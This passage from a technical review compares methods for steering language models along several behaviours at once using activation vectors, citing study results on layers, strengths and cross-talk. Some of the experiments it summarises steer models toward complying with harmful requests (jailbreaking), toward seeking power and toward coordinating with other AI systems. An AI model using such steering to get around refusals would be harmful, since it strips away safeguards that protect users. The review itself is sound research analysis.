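The last row combines both miscounts. All 300 features steer, but Khan and colleagues tested them on only one behaviour, so they are 300 ways to make Llama refuse. They also didn't test random directions, so it isn't clear how many of the 300 would steer better than a random direction applied at the same strength.

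Khan and colleagues' main finding is that features whose directions lie close to many others needed less steering strength, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. They suggest that steering along one feature also activates its neighbours in proportion to their cosines, which helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. If so, the easiest features to steer with are also among the least independent.

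*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features for steering a single behaviour, and found that adding more top-ranked features didn't consistently improve steering under any of them. Beyond some point, features with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

A feature that changes a model's behaviour may not change the behaviour its label describes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, features whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI gave Qwen3 1.7B a contemplative voice and made Gemma 2 2B write as "we". A feature's effect can also differ between contexts, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes checking whether these effects share a few directions or spread across many. If they spread across many, the feature has no fixed column in the table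 of effects.

Counting the concepts that features can reach avoids some of these problems, because several features that produce the same concept add only one to the count, and features that produce no concept add nothing. In the CLIP study, a sampled quarter of one layer's features reached about 550 of 5,000 concepts, while the same share of individual neurons reached about 50. However, this method still counts concepts reached one at a time, regardless of what else each push changes.

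## Steering several behaviours at once in language models

The main experiments on steering several behaviours together have combined at most five, far too few to approach a limit set by the thousands of dimensions in the activation space. Yet adding three steering vectors can already make a model's output repetitive and nonsensical. This usually happens because the vectors are too large or point in similar directions, or because the behaviours overlap in meaning. Simply adding the vectors has worked for two or three behaviours when the layers and strengths were suitable.

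### One behaviour at a time

Even a single steering vector needs careful tuning. A 2025 study of 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures, found that some kinds of behaviour were much easier to steer than others. A trait typically became stronger and then weaker again as the steering strength increased. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that a vector's effect varied widely between prompts. For some behaviours, a vector that worked on average had the opposite effect on many prompts.

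How well steering works depends as much on the layer as on the strength. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested four layers and five strengths for each of three attributes: answering in another language, complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) and being concise. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. At the latest of the four layers, language steering scored close to zero at every strength. Steering for jailbreaking and conciseness generally worked best at the second-earliest layer.

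The same steering strength also has different effects for different vectors. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B towards and away from seeking power. The effect levelled off at about −0.6 times the difference of means and peaked at about 0.5 times, so steering by the full difference overshot. For each trait, they therefore found the interval over which the response rises steadily and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

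### Plain addition at separate layers

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) found that summing the vectors for several behaviours into one was "largely unsuccessful", while injecting them at different places in the model looked more promising. Other researchers later had partial success combining two instructions at separate layers, or wealth-seeking and power-seeking at a single layer.

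Kang and colleagues tested the separate-layer approach more widely. They added each vector at the layer and strength they had selected for it alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the jailbreak vector at layer 14. They scored the results with a harmonic mean of the success rates and the relevance of the replies, so a low value for any one of these lowered the whole score.

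Steering language and jailbreaking together scored higher on average than a prompt asking for both, in all four models. Steering all three attributes together also scored higher than the prompt in every model, but steering language and conciseness generally scored lower. This is probably partly because models readily give short answers when asked but often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to, so prompting is a weak baseline whenever jailbreaking is one of the goals.

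The experiment shows that plain addition can work, but Kang and colleagues did not run the same pairs at a single layer, so it is unclear whether separate layers were the reason. They did add the jailbreak and conciseness vectors at the same layer in the three-attribute runs, and the combination still beat the prompt.

### Four methods compared

Other researchers have replaced plain addition with more elaborate edits. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, combined three vectors labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism in Qwen3.5 4B. At each of 12 layers, GEMS makes the three vectors perpendicular to the attention block's output and to one another. It then replaces the output with a weighted mix of the output and the three vectors, keeping the output's original length. With the weights Deng used, this rotates the output by at most 8.6 degrees.

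*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the subspace that the traits' directions span, with two dimensions per trait. If a token's state points away from some of the wanted traits, ORBIT turns the state's whole component in that subspace towards a weighted sum of those traits' directions. The further the state is from a trait, the more weight that trait gets. An optional push, called the boost, then strengthens the effect. ORBIT makes these edits before every attention and feed-forward block.

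ORBIT lets a person choose which traits to increase and which to decrease, but not how strongly each one appears, because the token's state sets the traits' relative weights and the whole boost has a single strength. Even if ORBIT worked perfectly, it would therefore not give independent control of graded behaviours.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn the steering vectors by gradient descent. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces a state h by

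h′ = h + G_1(h)θ_1 + … + G_T(h)θ_T,

where θ_t is the vector for attribute t and G_t(h) is a learned gate between 0 and 1. Training makes the steered activations of bad answers resemble those of good ones. It also penalises overlap between the vectors and encourages most gates to stay closed. Afterwards, the method rescales h′ to the length of h.

Ogasawara and colleagues set a trait's level instead of adding a fixed amount. They measure where the current state lies between the negative and positive means, then move it to the target position, so a state already there does not move. To steer several traits at once, they first change to coordinates in which each steering vector has its own axis.

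| Study and model | Number combined | Method | Success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang, four models | 2 or 3 | plain addition at chosen layers | beat prompting, except for language with conciseness | more variable across languages with 3 |
| Deng, Qwen3.5 4B | 3 | plain addition | repetitive, meaningless text | maths accuracy from 92% to 4% |
| Deng, Qwen3.5 4B | 3 | GEMS | related words more likely on 58–88% of prompts | maths accuracy from 92% to 98% |
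| Ghasemi, Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | plain addition | mean trait score from 1.9 to 2.3 out of 10 | coherence from 93 to 86 out of 100 |
| Ghasemi, Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | ORBIT | mean trait score from 1.9 to 3.8 | coherence from 93 to 90 |
| Ogasawara, Llama 2 7B | 2 | plain addition | sycophancy from 85% to 51.5% | warmth from 61.5% to 30%, though steered up |
| Ogasawara, Llama 2 7B | 2 | setting levels, orthogonalised | sycophancy from 85% to 51.5% | warmth from 61.5% to 43% |
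| Nguyen, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | MAT-Steer | 8.5 to 12 points more on three question sets | reported no loss of general ability |

The rows are not directly comparable, since the studies measure different things. Deng's 98%, for instance, is accuracy on 50 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test. It shows that the model could still do arithmetic while being steered, not that its replies were empathetic, accountable and minimal. The steered model solved only three more problems than the unsteered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

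Deng's better evidence for the behaviours themselves comes from a test of word probabilities. Deng took six directions, three in each of two scenarios, and picked the 50 tokens that each direction promotes most on its own. When three directions were active together, these tokens became more likely on 70% to 88% of prompts for five of the six directions. The share for empathy was 58%, which could be chance. Random vectors averaged 48% but ranged from 10% to 76%, so a random vector can score as high as the weakest of the five.

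Ghasemi and colleagues had a language model score how strongly each reply showed the intended traits. These scores can be used to compare steering methods, but not to compare results for different numbers of traits. Each trait appears equally often among the single traits, the pairs and the triples, so the average score without steering should be the same for all three. For five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B, it was 3.80 for single traits, 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for triples. Perhaps the rating model gives higher scores when it rates several traits together.

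The share of traits that improved is easier to interpret. With three traits, ORBIT improved between 39% and 72% of the targeted traits, depending on the model and data set, and plain addition improved between 28% and 58%. ORBIT did better in five of the six comparisons. The exact figures are less certain than the ranking, because the paper's text gives 57% for pairs of traits in one model, while its table gives 81%. Ghasemi and colleagues also used a second judge model to check the results for one model, and the methods ranked the same for two and three traits.

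MAT-Steer performed worse when other groups tested it. When Ghasemi and colleagues retrained it to make replies more helpful, more coherent and shorter, all three measures got slightly worse. On two and three personality traits, it barely changed the scores. Ogasawara and colleagues could not reproduce its original data split, and their unsteered model answered 89% of one question set correctly, compared with 48% in the original paper. Both groups were promoting competing methods, but their results make the original gains less certain.

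### Pushes that are too long

Adding several vectors makes the push longer, and adding them at many layers makes it longer still. The sum of k unit vectors with a common cosine c has length

√(k + k(k − 1)c).

The sum of three perpendicular steering vectors of equal length is 1.7 times as long as one of them, but if their pairwise cosines are 0.8, the sum is 2.8 times as long. If this longer sum is added at 12 layers and the layers pass it on unchanged, the total push can be about 33 times as long as one vector added once.

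Deng's plain-addition experiment had both problems. The three vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, and Deng added them at 12 consecutive layers. At a strength of 0.3, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 15 to about 80,000. At 0.5, the state grew to 3.4 times its usual length, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. Kang and colleagues added each vector at only one layer, and their vectors were nearly perpendicular. These differences may well explain why plain addition worked for them and failed for Deng.

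GEMS avoids the growth, but Deng's tests do not show that keeping the length constant prevents the collapse, because no run removed that constraint alone. In one run that kept the constraint but edited each layer's full output instead of the attention output, accuracy still fell to 4%. Deng attributes this to damage to factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, but the size of the edit is an equally plausible reason. Turning the entire state by several degrees at layer after layer changes it much more than turning one block's contribution, even if the length stays the same.

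Steering strength has a similarly abrupt effect in Ghasemi and colleagues' data. Averaged over pairs of personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B, plain addition gave a coherence of 90 at half the reference strength, 46 at the full strength and 6 at double. The trait scores stayed near 2 out of 10, so plain addition did not steer these pairs well at any of these strengths.

Without the boost, ORBIT raised the same pairs from an unsteered level of about 1.7 out of 10 to 2.4. With the standard boost, they reached 3.5. More than half of the gain therefore came from the boost, an added push that does not preserve length. Doubling the boost lowered coherence from 82 to 57.

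Preserving the state's length is also not enough to steer two behaviours at once. Ghasemi and colleagues rotated the state towards empathy and sycophancy separately, then combined the rotations in six ways. Coherence stayed above 90 in all six and empathy rose in most, but sycophancy never exceeded 2.0, compared with 1.9 without steering. ORBIT's joint rotation raised sycophancy to 3.4.

Choosing how far to push each individual state may matter more than the geometry of the vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on truthfulness, toxicity and bias and measured the percentage of correct answers:

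| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 59.5 | 89 | 63 |
| plain addition, full difference of means | 48 | 47 | 43.5 |
| plain addition, learned range | 59 | 81 | 54 |
| setting levels | 72 | 96 | 84 |
| setting levels, orthogonalised | 69.5 | 95 | 78.5 |

A better choice of range reversed much of the loss from plain addition, and setting levels produced a gain instead. ORBIT and MAT-Steer likewise push a state less, or not at all, when it already shows the wanted behaviour. However, setting a level gives every prompt the same value along that direction, so the later layers lose any information carried by the differences between prompts.

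### What orthogonalising changes

Chance overlap between unrelated vectors is too small to explain these failures. With five random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the total cross-talk has a typical size of 0.035. The vectors in the experiments overlap far more. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems have a cosine of 0.87. In Ghasemi and colleagues' data, the vectors for the tones "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45 at one layer, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" 0.46.

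Some overlap comes from how people make the vectors. Deng subtracts the same neutral mean from the mean for each of the three attributes. Even if all four means varied independently by equal amounts, the three resulting vectors would have pairwise cosines of 0.5, because the same neutral mean is subtracted in each.

GEMS removes overlap with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and continues in this way. Suppose two unit steering vectors have a cosine of 0.8, with coordinates

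u_1 = (1, 0), u_2 = (0.8, 0.6),

and each is also the readout direction of its behaviour. The procedure subtracts (0.8, 0) from u_2 and rescales the rest to (0, 1). Adding this new vector raises behaviour 2 by 0.6 and leaves behaviour 1 alone. But adding u_1 still raises behaviour 2 by 0.8. The procedure has removed the cross-talk in one direction only, and which direction depends on the order of the vectors.

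The new vector also has a cosine of only 0.6 with the original. If three vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.8, the third ends up with a cosine of 0.54 with its original, since the procedure removes everything it shares with the first two. Removing the shared part is an improvement if it is a side effect of how the vectors were made, but if it produces the behaviour, the later vectors lose much of their effect.

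Orthogonalising sometimes creates cross-talk. The "cat" and "happy" steering vectors from the first section, (1, 0) and (1, 1), have readouts (1, −1) and (0, 1) respectively, and neither vector affects the other's readout. Gram–Schmidt changes the "happy" vector to (0, 1), which lowers "cat" by 1 for every unit it adds to "happy". Avoiding this requires estimating the readouts, and none of these four methods does so from the later layers.

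Deng's measurements after the last edited layer show what the procedure did in practice. Deng projected the change in the state onto three perpendicular directions, the first of which contains most of what the vectors share:

| Layer 22 | First direction | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| GEMS without orthogonalising | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Orthogonalising nearly halved the shared component and strengthened the second direction, but hardly changed the third. The three attributes became more balanced mainly because the dominant one shrank. Steering without orthogonalising left maths accuracy unchanged at 92%, so overlap did not cause the collapse in this model. Deng reports that the text generated without orthogonalising was grammatical but that one attribute overwhelmed the others.

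Ogasawara and colleagues use the word differently. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the k steering vectors, which must be linearly independent. They compute the coordinates

z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx

of a state x (written here in a shorter equivalent form). Adding u_j to x raises the j-th coordinate by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. One can therefore set the traits in any order with the same result.

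However, changing the j-th coordinate by c still adds c·u_j to the state, so the push's direction and its cross-talk b_i·u_j with the model's own readouts are unchanged. The new coordinates only change how far one pushes. The traits are independent in these coordinates by construction, but they are independent in the model's behaviour only if the later layers read the same coordinates.

Ogasawara and colleagues' results fit this analysis. They varied one trait's strength and recorded the standard deviation of another trait's score. Over ten pairings of strongly overlapping traits, that standard deviation averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with orthogonalised levels. Setting levels without orthogonalising gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67. Orthogonalising therefore made the order irrelevant but did not lower the average interference.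 It slightly widened the range over which they could steer one trait when the other was at its positive end.

MAT-Steer's softer penalty lets related attributes overlap somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues note that all their vectors can be orthogonal if the number of attributes is far below d = 4,096, but their experiments combined only a few attributes.

### Behaviours that overlap in meaning

Warmth and sycophancy show what happens when the behaviours themselves are hard to separate. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a model that comforts people without simply agreeing with them. They measured how often Llama 2 7B preferred the warm or the sycophantic answer:

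| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| more warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| both, orthogonalised levels | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points, while steering toward warmth raised it by only 4.5. Adding these two effects predicts 31% warmth when both are applied, close to the measured 30%, so most of the interference is linear cross-talk.

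If the effects are linear, the loss of warmth can still be corrected, because the two vectors affect the two behaviours in different proportions and some combination of them lowers sycophancy while leaving warmth unchanged. But regaining 35 points at 4.5 points per unit would take a warmth push of almost eight units, far outside the range in which such vectors usually work. The two behaviours are independent in the sense of rank but not in practice, like the politeness and formality directions 5 degrees apart in an earlier section.

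Orthogonalised levels recovered 13 of the lost points and left sycophancy unchanged. By the published formula, orthogonalising should make no difference to plain addition, but Ogasawara and colleagues report a warmth of 42% with orthogonalising and 30% without. That improvement must come from some other difference between the runs, such as the range of strengths, so the table is weak evidence that orthogonalising helped.

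The training data are another reason for the difficulty. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their training examples in the plane of the two vectors, the region for warm but not sycophantic replies was almost empty. A difference of means cannot isolate warmth if most warm examples are also sycophantic. Warmth and sycophancy may be linked in the models as well as in the vectors, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2026 that training language models to be warmer can also make them more sycophantic.

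Steering two opposed behaviours at once can give a misleading impression of independent control. Ghasemi and colleagues raised the "casual" score from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 while lowering the "expert" score from 7.3 to 1.4. Their prompts define an expert reply by its academic tone and advanced vocabulary, and a casual one by simple language, so a single steering direction could plausibly produce both changes. Making a reply both more casual and more expert would be a harder test.

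### Nonlinear interaction

Some combinations of steering vectors have effects that differ from the sum of their separate effects. Deng measured the cosine between the model's final state and each of three directions. It was 0.64 to 0.66 when Deng added that direction alone, but 0.38 to 0.43 when Deng added all three. Deng attributes the drop to overlap between the vectors.

Deng found that the measured cosines fell by 34% to 43%, which is more than overlap alone would predict. The sum of three vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.8 has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them, so each vector should reinforce the other two. Even if the total strength were divided by three, a simple sum would lower the measured cosines by only about a tenth. The later layers must have responded nonlinearly, which is unsurprising because Deng took these measurements at a strength where the output had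 already collapsed.

The evidence for nonlinear interaction at workable strengths is weak. In the warmth experiment, adding the separate effects predicts 45.5% sycophancy, but the measured rate was 51.5%. The warmth vector hardly changed sycophancy by itself, perhaps because sycophancy was already near its maximum at 85%, but raised it by 5.5 points once the other vector had lowered it. The 6-point gap between the predicted and measured rates could also be noise.

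Kang and colleagues found that adding the jailbreak vector to the language vector in Qwen2.5 32B reduced the score only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the jailbreak vector in the late layers. They treat this as preliminary support for the idea that orthogonal vectors combine better. This evidence is suggestive at most, because they injected both vectors well before those layers, and later layers could have mixed the two effects in ways that cosine similarity does not capture.

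### Estimating which outputs are reachable

*GenCtrl* (2026) addresses which combinations of behaviours are reachable, without assuming linear readouts. It treats a generative model as a black box, as in control theory. A person supplies an input, and the output has some measurable property, such as its length or tone. An output value is reachable from a starting state if some input leads to it, and controllable if it is reachable from every starting state. *GenCtrl* estimates the sets of reachable and controllable values by sampling, with a guarantee that the estimates are probably close to correct given enough samples. The guarantee assumes only that the measured outputs are bounded.

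A simple version of such a guarantee follows from counting. Divide the possible outputs into cells, and suppose that a random input lands in a particular cell with probability at least p. The chance that N independent inputs all miss it is at most exp(−pN). At most 1/p cells can be this likely, so

N ≥ ln(1/(pδ))/p

samples are enough to find all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 760 samples.

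The number of samples needed to find every combination grows quickly with the number of behaviours. Ten on/off behaviours have 1,024 combinations, and if all were equally likely, finding every one would take about 10,000 samples. For 20 behaviours, it would take about 18 million. A combination that never appears in the samples may still be reachable through inputs that the sampling rarely produces.

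*GenCtrl* applied its method to language models and image generators and found that controllability was fragile and depended strongly on the experimental set-up. The controls were a person's inputs in a dialogue, not activations, so the results do not show which outputs a steering vector can produce. But the method does not depend on the kind of input, so the strengths of a few steering vectors could serve as the controls.

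### How close the experiments come to a dimensional limit

Ghasemi and colleagues combined up to five behaviours. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B with all five conversational tones at once, ORBIT scored 4.9 out of 10 with coherence of 82, and plain addition scored 4.6 with coherence of 87. They give no unsteered score for this test, so it is unclear how much either method raised the score. In experiments on written replies, Nguyen and colleagues steered qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity together. Deng combined three behaviours, Kang and colleagues two or three, and Ogasawara and colleagues mostly two.

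Five behaviours are about 0.1% of the 4,096 that the rank limit would allow in that model. None of the studies kept adding behaviours until control failed for lack of dimensions. Ogasawara and colleagues assume that there are no more vectors than dimensions.

The studies also did little to check whether steering changed other behaviours. They measured coherence, perplexity, maths accuracy and scores on some standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When ORBIT steered three traits in Qwen2.5 7B, for example, accuracy stayed at 85% on maths problems and fell from 69% to 65% on choosing plausible continuations. These measures can reveal general damage, but a model could become more flattering or more cautious without doing worse on any of them.

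An experimenter could test the rank limit with four behaviours rather than thousands. Three fixed vectors can set at most three graded behaviours exactly, so the experimenter would measure all four under many combinations of the vectors' strengths and check whether small changes in the fourth always follow from changes in the other three.
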